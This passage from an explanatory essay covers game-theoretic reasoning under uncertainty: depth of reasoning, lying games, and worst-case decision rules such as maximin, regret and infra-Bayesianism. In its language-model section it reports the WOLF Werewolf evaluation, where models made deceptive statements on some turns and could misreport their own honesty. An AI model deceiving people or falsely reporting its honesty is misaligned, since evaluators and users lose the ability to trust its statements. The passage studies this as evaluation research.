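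A person's depth of reasoning may also vary between games. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2020), in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games*, warn that the choice of game can affect the measured depth enough to invalidate it, and Chen and colleagues quote a correlation of only 0.10 between their subjects' depths in ring games and in guessing games. Against computers, 38 per cent of Chen and colleagues' students had the same depth in both kinds of game, compared with about 33 per cent expected by chance. The students' rankings were more stable. If one student reasoned more deeply than another in one game, that order was over three times as likely to stay the same in the other game as to reverse.

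### The depth that pays

The best depth for a player may differ from the depth people usually use. In the money request game, the best request was 17, which takes three steps. Arad and Rubinstein tried another version, in which a player who asks for 20 gets the bonus if the other asks for 11. Almost nobody asks for 11, but the change made 20 look more attractive, and 47 per cent of the 72 students asked for 19. The best request there was 18, which earned 27.4 on average, compared with 21.4 for 17. Against Chen and colleagues' computers, a player does best by following the reasoning to the end.

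As in the simulations, the best depth depends on the opponent. The figures from these experiments are useful against opponents who resemble the subjects, mostly students playing anonymously for small sums. They are much less useful against someone who has read the same papers and can plan one step beyond what she learned from them.

The subjects also had good reason to trust the rules, as subjects in laboratory experiments usually do. Kneeland told them in the instructions that they could complain to a university committee if the experimenters deceived them.

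The results show that arguments with many layers, such as the one in the electronic mail game, predict people's behaviour poorly.

### Lies in the laboratory

In 2006 Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang reported experiments in which one player, the sender, can gain by lying to another, the receiver. The sender learns a number and sends the receiver a message about it, which may be false. The receiver then picks a number and earns more the closer it is to the true one. The sender earns most when the receiver's pick is too high by a fixed amount.

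Suppose the true number is equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and the sender wants the receiver to pick a number 4 higher than the true one. In equilibrium, the message carries no information, so the receiver ignores it and picks 5. Cai and Wang found that senders told the truth and receivers believed them more often than equilibrium predicts.

Limited depth is one explanation. Suppose a sender of depth 0 tells the truth and a receiver of depth 0 believes it. A sender of depth 1 exaggerates by 4 where she can, reporting 1 as 5, 3 as 7, and anything higher as 9. A receiver who expects this pattern can work backwards, picking 1 after hearing "5", 3 after hearing "7" and 7 after hearing "9", so a shallow sender's lies still give away information. Some senders may also dislike lying, as Farrell and Rabin inferred from the bargaining experiment.

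Cai and Wang's players share some interests, but in 2003 Vincent Crawford modelled lying between enemies, who share none. One of his examples is D-Day, when the Allies feinted towards Calais and landed in Normandy. If it is common knowledge that both sides are rational, an announcement that doesn't itself change the payoffs has no effect, as with the stranger's reassurance. Crawford therefore adds players with fixed habits, such as believing every announcement or always assuming the opposite.

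In a simplified version, an attacker names one of two places as the target and then attacks either one. The attack succeeds if the defender guards the wrong place. Suppose 60 per cent of defenders believe announcements, 10 per cent assume the opposite, and 30 per cent work out what attackers will do. An attacker who knows these proportions always lies and succeeds 60 per cent of the time, but never against the defenders who work it out.

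Now suppose that 30 per cent of defenders believe announcements, 10 per cent assume the opposite, and 60 per cent reason about what the attacker will do. An attacker who always lied would succeed only 30 per cent of the time. In equilibrium, attackers lie half the time, a third of the defenders who reason about the attacker guard the announced place, and every attack has an even chance of success. The defenders who believe announcements now do as well as everyone else, because the presence of the others keeps attackers from always lying. In Crawford's model, rational players exploit naive ones in some equilibria and protect them in others.

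Receivers in Cai and Wang's experiment believed senders more often than the theory predicts. This was reasonable because senders also told the truth more often than predicted, so the receivers' credulity does not necessarily make them easy victims for Crawford's liar.

Shallow reasoning can also affect people who can stay silent but can't lie. Suppose job applicants have scores from 1 to 5, and an employer pays each silent applicant the average score of everyone who is silent. If all are silent, the average is 3, so applicants with 4 or 5 gain by revealing their scores. The average then falls to 2, so the applicant with 3 should reveal hers. That lowers it to 1.5, so the applicant with 2 should do the same. In laboratory versions, some players other than the worst-placed also stay silent. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann note that limited depth of reasoning can explain this, since each further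 disclosure requires another step of reasoning.

### Language models

Researchers can also have a language model play a game and state its beliefs about what the opponent is hiding. The recent studies below compare those beliefs with a known standard, but don't measure how many layers the model uses.

Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, had three small open models play five games with hidden information, including simplified poker and liar's dice, against four kinds of opponent. At each decision, they used a separate prompt to get the model's probabilities for what the opponent was hiding. They compared these with the probabilities that Bayes's rule gives if the opponent follows an equilibrium strategy. To match them, the models would have had to shift 25 to 29 percentage points of probability on average. The models' error was only 16 to 29 per cent smaller than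 if they had treated every possibility as equally likely.

The models' actions also fitted their stated beliefs poorly. They chose a best response to those beliefs 39 to 53 per cent of the time, compared with 36 to 38 per cent expected by chance. The models may have acted on beliefs other than those they stated, since the actions and beliefs came from separate prompts. The equilibrium standard is also exactly right for only one of the four opponents. The models had 12 to 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the most capable systems.

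In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, on a version of chess in which each player can secretly make another piece the royal one, which the opponent must capture to win. Each turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where its opponent's royal piece was, which Joshi checked against a log of the game. The model made 62 captures that it thought were more than 50 per cent likely to take the royal piece, and only one did. Its squared error on captures was about seven times what it would have been if it had given every piece the same probability.

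These captures are a biased sample, because an exposed piece is less likely to be the royal one. This model had also been the worst calibrated of those tested on another benchmark. Four other model configurations showed a weaker form of the problem, but with only 8 to 24 such captures each. The opponent followed a fixed rule and didn't model the language model, so the failure occurred without any regress of beliefs about beliefs.

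On detecting lies, Joshi cites WOLF, a 2025 evaluation that uses the party game Werewolf, in which a few players secretly belong to the hostile side. Models on the hostile side made deceptive statements on 31 per cent of their turns, and the other players correctly judged who was being deceptive only about 52 per cent of the time. These judgements were scored against the speaker's own report of whether it had been honest, so a model that lied and then reported being honest would have distorted the score.

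## Decision rules that need no model of the opponent's mind

An agent can look for an action that turns out acceptably whatever the opponent is thinking, instead of following the regress further than the opponent does. Several decision rules are designed to find such actions, but each involves a trade-off.

### A guarantee against every depth

Someone hides a prize on the left or the right, and you can search one side. Finding the prize is worth 3 to you on the left and 1 on the right, and the hider loses whatever you gain. As with the three bridges, the hider can use any argument for searching one side as a reason to hide the prize on the other.

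Suppose you search left with probability *x*. You then average 3*x* if the prize is on the left and 1 − *x* if it is on the right. The smaller of these is largest when they are equal, at *x* = 1/4, and you then average 0.75 wherever the prize is. A maximin strategy makes your worst average result as good as possible. In a two-player zero-sum game it is also called a minimax strategy, because it keeps the opponent's best result as low as possible.

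The hider can hold you to 0.75 by hiding on the left a quarter of the time. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two figures are equal in every finite game of this kind if the players can randomise. The guarantee holds however deeply the hider reasons, even if he has done the same calculation and knows your odds, as long as he can't foresee which side you will pick this time.

But if the hider always used the left, a searcher who knew this would get 3, while you would still average 0.75, so you lose 2.25 by not modelling him. You can recover some of that by risking a little of the guaranteed 0.75. If you search left half the time, you average 1.5 when the prize is on the left and 0.5 when it is on the right. You then gain if he uses the left more than a quarter of the time, and your average never falls more than 0.25 below the guarantee.

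In *Some thoughts on the minimax principle* (1972), Aumann and Maschler discuss games played over several moves that they think cast doubt on minimax even when the game is zero-sum.

### When the other player is not an enemy

If you apply maximin to the stranger's deal, you refuse because in the worst case he is a cheat, even if only one stranger in a million cheats. In the investment game from the electronic mail example, a lone investor loses 2, so two maximin players both stay out, although each would gain 1 if both invested. Cooperation there depends on each player expecting the other to invest, but maximin players don't take expectations into account.

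The rule also encourages others to make threats. In the earlier example, where the threatener demands 2 and threatens damage worth 10, a maximin player gives in however unlikely the threatener is to carry out the threat.

It would be wrong to conclude that maximin always does badly outside zero-sum games. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, give this example, in which each cell shows Ann's payoff and then Bob's:

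| | Bob plays X | Bob plays Y | Bob plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann plays X | 1, 1 | 2, 9 | 7, 8 |
| Ann plays Y | 9, 2 | 5, 5 | 3, 4 |
| Ann plays Z | 8, 7 | 4, 3 | 6, 6 |

If neither player randomises, the only equilibrium is for both to play Y, and each gets 5. The worst payoffs from X, Y and Z are 1, 3 and 4, so a maximin player chooses Z, and two maximin players get 6 each. If Bob knows that Ann will play Z, he does best with X, which earns him 7, but Ann then gets 8.

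Hargreaves Heap and Seven also show that such examples need at least one player to have three or more actions. Across all symmetric three-by-three games with ranked payoffs, neither maximin nor equilibrium play does better overall. Maximin has practical advantages too, since a player needs to know only its own payoffs, and players with several maximin strategies don't have to agree on which to use. But a player who knows only its own payoffs can't tell whether it is in a game where maximin does better than equilibrium play.

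### The worst case over a set of probabilities

A less extreme rule uses whatever you do know about the odds. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler describe an agent with a set *C* of probability distributions instead of a single one. It values each action by its lowest expected utility,

min over *P* in *C* of *E*ₚ[*u*(action)],

and picks the action for which this is highest.

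Trusting the stranger is worth 4 − 10*p*, where *p* is the probability that he is a cheat. If you know only that *p* is between 0.1 and 0.3, trusting is worth at least 1, so you trust him. If *p* is between 0.2 and 0.5, trusting could be worth as little as −1, so you refuse. The rule is the same as ordinary expected utility when *C* contains a single distribution, and the same as maximin when *C* allows every *p* from 0 to 1.

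Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from conditions on a person's preferences. One condition is uncertainty aversion. For example, if an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions and you are indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, you must like letting a fair coin pick the colour at least as much as either bet. The coin gives you an even chance of winning whatever is in the urn. Another condition weakens the standard independence axiom, which requires that if you prefer one bet to another, you still prefer it after mixing both, in the same proportion, with any third bet. The weaker condition requires this only when the third bet is a fixed prize. Together with some milder conditions, these hold exactly when the person's choices follow the rule for some set *C*. Unless the person is indifferent to everything, only one closed and convex set fits their choices.

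Someone who observed enough of your choices could therefore work out your set, but the theorem doesn't specify which set to adopt. The rule's drawback is that favourable possibilities don't affect your choice. If *p* could be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.45, you refuse, even though trusting is better for most values in that range.

### Regret

Another rule, which Savage discussed in 1951, is to make your largest expected regret as small as possible. Regret is how much less you get than you would have got from the best action, given the facts. Your regret is 6 if you trust a cheat and 4 if you refuse an honest stranger. If you trust with probability *t*, your expected regret is 6*t* when he is a cheat and 4(1 − *t*) when he is honest. The larger of these is smallest at *t* = 0.4, where both are 2.4. Unlike the maximin player, you sometimes take the deal, because you count missed gains as well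 as losses.

However, regret depends on what else you could have done. Suppose the stranger also offers a larger deal, which gains you 10 if he is honest and loses you 20 if he is a cheat. Your largest possible regret is now 10 if you refuse both deals, 6 if you take the original deal and 20 if you take the larger one. No mixture of these choices lowers it below 6, so you take the original deal every time. The stranger has raised your chance of taking the original deal from 40 to 100 per cent by adding an offer that you turn down, so a cheat who knew your rule would always add it.

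*Non-Cooperative Games with Uncertainty* (Konczer, 2025) extends regret to several players. In one example, two generals must each choose a route through the hills or through a valley. In calm weather, the defender wins if he guards the route the attacker takes. A storm destroys an army that attacks through the hills but makes no difference in the valley. Neither general has any basis for forecasting the weather, and both know this.

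In Konczer's extended equilibrium, each general chooses a best response to the other's strategy, using his own probability for the weather. That probability has to be the one that maximises his expected regret. The results are:

| | Goes to the hills | Probability he gives to calm weather | Chance of winning he expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 29% | 71% | 59% |
| Attacker | 59% | 41% | 29% |

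Each general gives more weight to the weather that is worse for him, so their expected chances of winning add up to only 88 per cent. No common prior would produce these strategies. Konczer proves that every finite game of this kind has such an equilibrium, and that no player in it becomes certain of one state unless the state doesn't matter to them.

With this method, the generals don't need a forecast, but each still needs a model of the other, because he has to respond to the other's actual odds. Those odds depend on what the other general wants and whether he uses the same rule. The method therefore suits uncertainty about nature much better than uncertainty about a liar.

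### Equilibria that hold whatever the players believe

In a belief-free equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies whatever the unknown facts turn out to be, so players don't need to assign probabilities to those facts or to anyone's beliefs about them.

Few strategies meet this standard when cooperation is at stake. Suppose two players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs (1 each for cooperating, 0 each for cheating, 1.5 and −1 if only one cheats) don't know how patient the other is. Always cheating is belief-free, because if both players do it, neither can gain by changing, however patient they are. Now suppose that patient players cooperate until someone cheats, while impatient ones always cheat. If you value each round half as much as the one before, cooperating is worth 2 in total against a patient player and −1 against an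 impatient one, while cheating from the start is worth 1.5 and 0 respectively. Cooperating is therefore better only if you believe the other player is patient with probability above two-thirds.

*Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (2010) gives the general form of this result. Conditional cooperation is an equilibrium only if each player who cooperates thinks the other is likely enough to cooperate too. The other player's willingness to cooperate depends on a similar belief about you, which brings back the regress of beliefs about beliefs. In this game, a belief-free equilibrium avoids the regress but rules out conditional cooperation.

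### Changing the game

Someone who can write the rules may do better. The economist Robert Wilson complained that designers of auctions and other mechanisms relied too heavily on common knowledge. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) states his point as a requirement that a mechanism not depend on details that are common knowledge only inside the model.

Suppose a painting is worth 10 to you. In an auction where the winner pays the winning bid, you should bid less than 10, but how much less depends on what you expect the others to bid, and they have the same problem. If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, you should bid 10 whatever you expect the others to bid. When the highest rival bid is 8, you win and gain 2. When it is 12, you could win only by paying 2 more than the painting is worth to you.

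Suppose a designer wants to implement a rule that assigns an outcome to each combination of players' types. In 2005 Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris showed that, for a broad class of problems, the rule can be implemented in equilibrium under all possible beliefs, including every type in the universal type space, if and only if it is ex post incentive compatible. This means that each player does best by reporting their type truthfully when the others do, whatever the others' types are.

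The theorem guarantees only that the desired outcome is one equilibrium, and ruling out all others is harder. Suppose there are *n* bidders, and the object's value to each is that bidder's own estimate plus *γ* times each of the others' estimates. Truthful reporting can be an equilibrium whenever *γ* is below 1. But if each of the others might misreport by up to *d*, a bidder who adjusts to offset their errors might misreport by up to *γ*(*n* − 1)*d*. Repeating the argument drives the errors to zero only if *γ*(*n* − 1) is below 1, so with 11 bidders *γ* must be below 0.1. When this condition holds, each further layer of reasoning matters less, as it did in settling the two firms' outputs.

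When each player's value depends only on its own type, ex post incentive compatibility is equivalent to strategy-proofness, meaning that each player does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium* (2019) notes that strategy-proofness is often too restrictive when players' values depend on one another's types.

With the stranger, a mechanism might be a trusted third party who holds your money until the stranger delivers. You gain 4 if he is honest and lose nothing if he isn't, so you can accept without estimating *p*. If the third party charges 0.5, you gain 3.5 or lose 0.5, and you should accept whenever *p* is below 0.875. You then need an estimate of *p*, but a very rough one will usually do. You also have to trust the third party, and a stranger who recommends one may have chosen an accomplice.

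### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

All these rules start from a list of possibilities, and an agent that is smaller than its world can't list everything. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that the errors in Bayesian predictions can be bounded even when the truth is missing from the prior, but that the known proofs that an agent will act well assume the prior includes it. Infra-Bayesianism, which Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy introduced in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, is an attempt to do without that assumption. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes the parts of the world that the agent can model and allows every distribution for the rest. The agent then maximises its worst-case expected payoff.

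*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) illustrates the motive for such rules with a betting game. Omega, the reliable predictor, asks one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A player gains $1.10 for a correct answer, loses $1 for a wrong one, and may refuse to bet. Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his answers don't affect which question he gets. He thinks he will be right at least half the time, so he bets. But Omega foresees his answers and, whenever he would get at least one question wrong, asks him one of those. Bob is right only when he would have answered both correctly, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses $0.475 per round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, refuses to bet because she allows for every way Omega might choose the question.

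If Omega can't foresee a coin toss, Ingrid can do better by answering at random than by refusing. She is then right half the time whichever question she gets, and gains $0.05 per round on average. Bob could also avoid losing money by including in his prior an Omega that predicts his answers, so the example shows the danger of short lists of hypotheses more than it refutes Bayesian reasoning.

The framework also repairs a fault in the simpler worst-case rule. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Bet A pays 1 if the ball you draw is black or yellow, and bet B pays 1 if it is red or yellow. The worst-case expected payoff is 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, so you choose A. You then learn that the ball isn't yellow. If you update every distribution in your set by Bayes's rule, the chance of red is at least 1/3 but the chance of black could be 0, so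 you now prefer B. The rule has made you abandon your plan because of something you knew in advance you might learn.

An infra-Bayesian agent values a plan with payoff *f* by the smallest value of

*λE*[*f*] + *b*

over a set of weighted distributions, each with its own weight *λ* and fixed amount *b*. When it rules out a possibility, it adds to *b* what the plan would have earned there. If yellow has probability *y*, both bets would have earned *y* from yellow balls. A is therefore worth *y* + (2/3 − *y*) = 2/3 for every *y*, while B is worth *y* + 1/3, which could be as low as 1/3. The agent keeps to A.

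Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working version. In their main test, an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, which pay 1 with probability 0.7 and 0.3, without knowing which is which. In risky worlds, the better machine also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent puts no probability on being in a risky world. These are the median total regrets:

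| Share of risky worlds | Infra-Bayesian | Bayesian expecting that share | Bayesian expecting 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the risky worlds, the badly mistaken Bayesian suffered the catastrophe in 65 per cent of runs, compared with 4 per cent for the other two agents. In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent lost about as much as it would have by using the worse machine a hundred times.

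The test would be more convincing if it included a moderately cautious Bayesian. The reported figures imply that, in a risky world, the dangerous machine causes a catastrophe about once in a hundred tries. These catastrophes reduce its reward by 10 per try on average, and its reward is otherwise only 0.4 higher than the other machine's. A Bayesian who knew which machine had the higher ordinary reward would avoid it if she thought the chance of a risky world was above 4 per cent. She could do this even with an inaccurate prior, as long as it wasn't extremely optimistic.

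Worst-case reasoning can allow cooperation. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, an online essay, proposes an agent for repeated games that acts on its most promising hypothesis until the evidence contradicts it, then tries another. A hypothesis can be partial, such as "after I make these three moves, the other player will cooperate for as long as I do". If at least one hypothesis is true, a sufficiently patient agent eventually does at least as well as that hypothesis guarantees. The essay conjectures, but does not prove, that two such agents will usually reach an outcome where no alternative is better for both. It also assumes that an agent can always recover from a failed experiment, which excludes opponents who never forgive and frauds whose losses can't be recovered.

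### Whether each rule hides a prior

A Bayesian can object that these rules still assume probabilities, only implicitly. *$500 Bounty/Contest*, an online post, describes infra-Bayesianism as ordinary Bayesian reasoning by an agent who believes that an adversary controls whatever the agent is unsure of. The examples above support the objection. Searching left a quarter of the time is a best response to a hider who uses the left a quarter of the time. The regret rule's 40 per cent chance of trusting the stranger suits someone who puts *p* at exactly 0.4. Konczer accepts the point and calls his solution a Bayesian equilibrium whose priors come from the regret rule.

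But no single prior can reproduce all the choices of someone who uses a set of priors. Suppose again that *p* is between 0.2 and 0.5, so you refuse the stranger's deal. A neighbour then offers a side bet that pays you 6.5 if the stranger is a cheat and costs you 3.9 if he is honest. You refuse the bet too, because you would lose 1.82 on average if *p* were 0.2. A Bayesian with a single prior would refuse the deal only if *p* were at least 0.4, and the bet only if *p* were at most 0.375, so she would take at least one of them.

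A Bayesian can point out that taking both the deal and the bet gains you 0.1 if the stranger is honest and 0.5 if he is a cheat. By refusing each separately, you turned down a certain profit, though you would have accepted the two as a package. Someone who uses a set of probabilities therefore has to consider offers together, which is hard when they arrive one at a time.

The best argument for using a set of probabilities is that it is easier to justify than a single number. Past records might support the claim that between 20 and 50 per cent of strangers cheat, even when no evidence would support 38 per cent over 42. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* builds on this by using one set of priors to define two kinds of rationality. A choice is objectively rational if it is at least as good as the alternative under every prior in the set, and subjectively rational if its worst case is at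 least as good as the alternative's. If *p* is between 0.1 and 0.3, trusting the stranger is objectively rational, and you could defend it to anyone who accepts the range. If *p* is between 0.2 and 0.5, neither trusting nor refusing is objectively rational, so you refuse because refusing has the better worst case.

This defence works when the whole range falls on one side of 0.4. When it doesn't, the decision depends on the upper end, and justifying an upper limit of 0.39 rather than 0.41 is no easier than justifying a single number. Mechanism designers have a similar problem, because many mechanisms can be equally good in the worst case. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) describes two existing ways to choose among them. One considers only distributions close to a baseline and the other breaks ties with a conjecture about the true distribution, so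 both reintroduce something very like a prior.

The objection is weakest in the zero-sum games where minimax began. The hider wants you to find as little as possible, so it is reasonable to prepare for the worst. A stranger from an ordinary crowd has no such aim, and treating him as though he did is itself an assumption about his mind.
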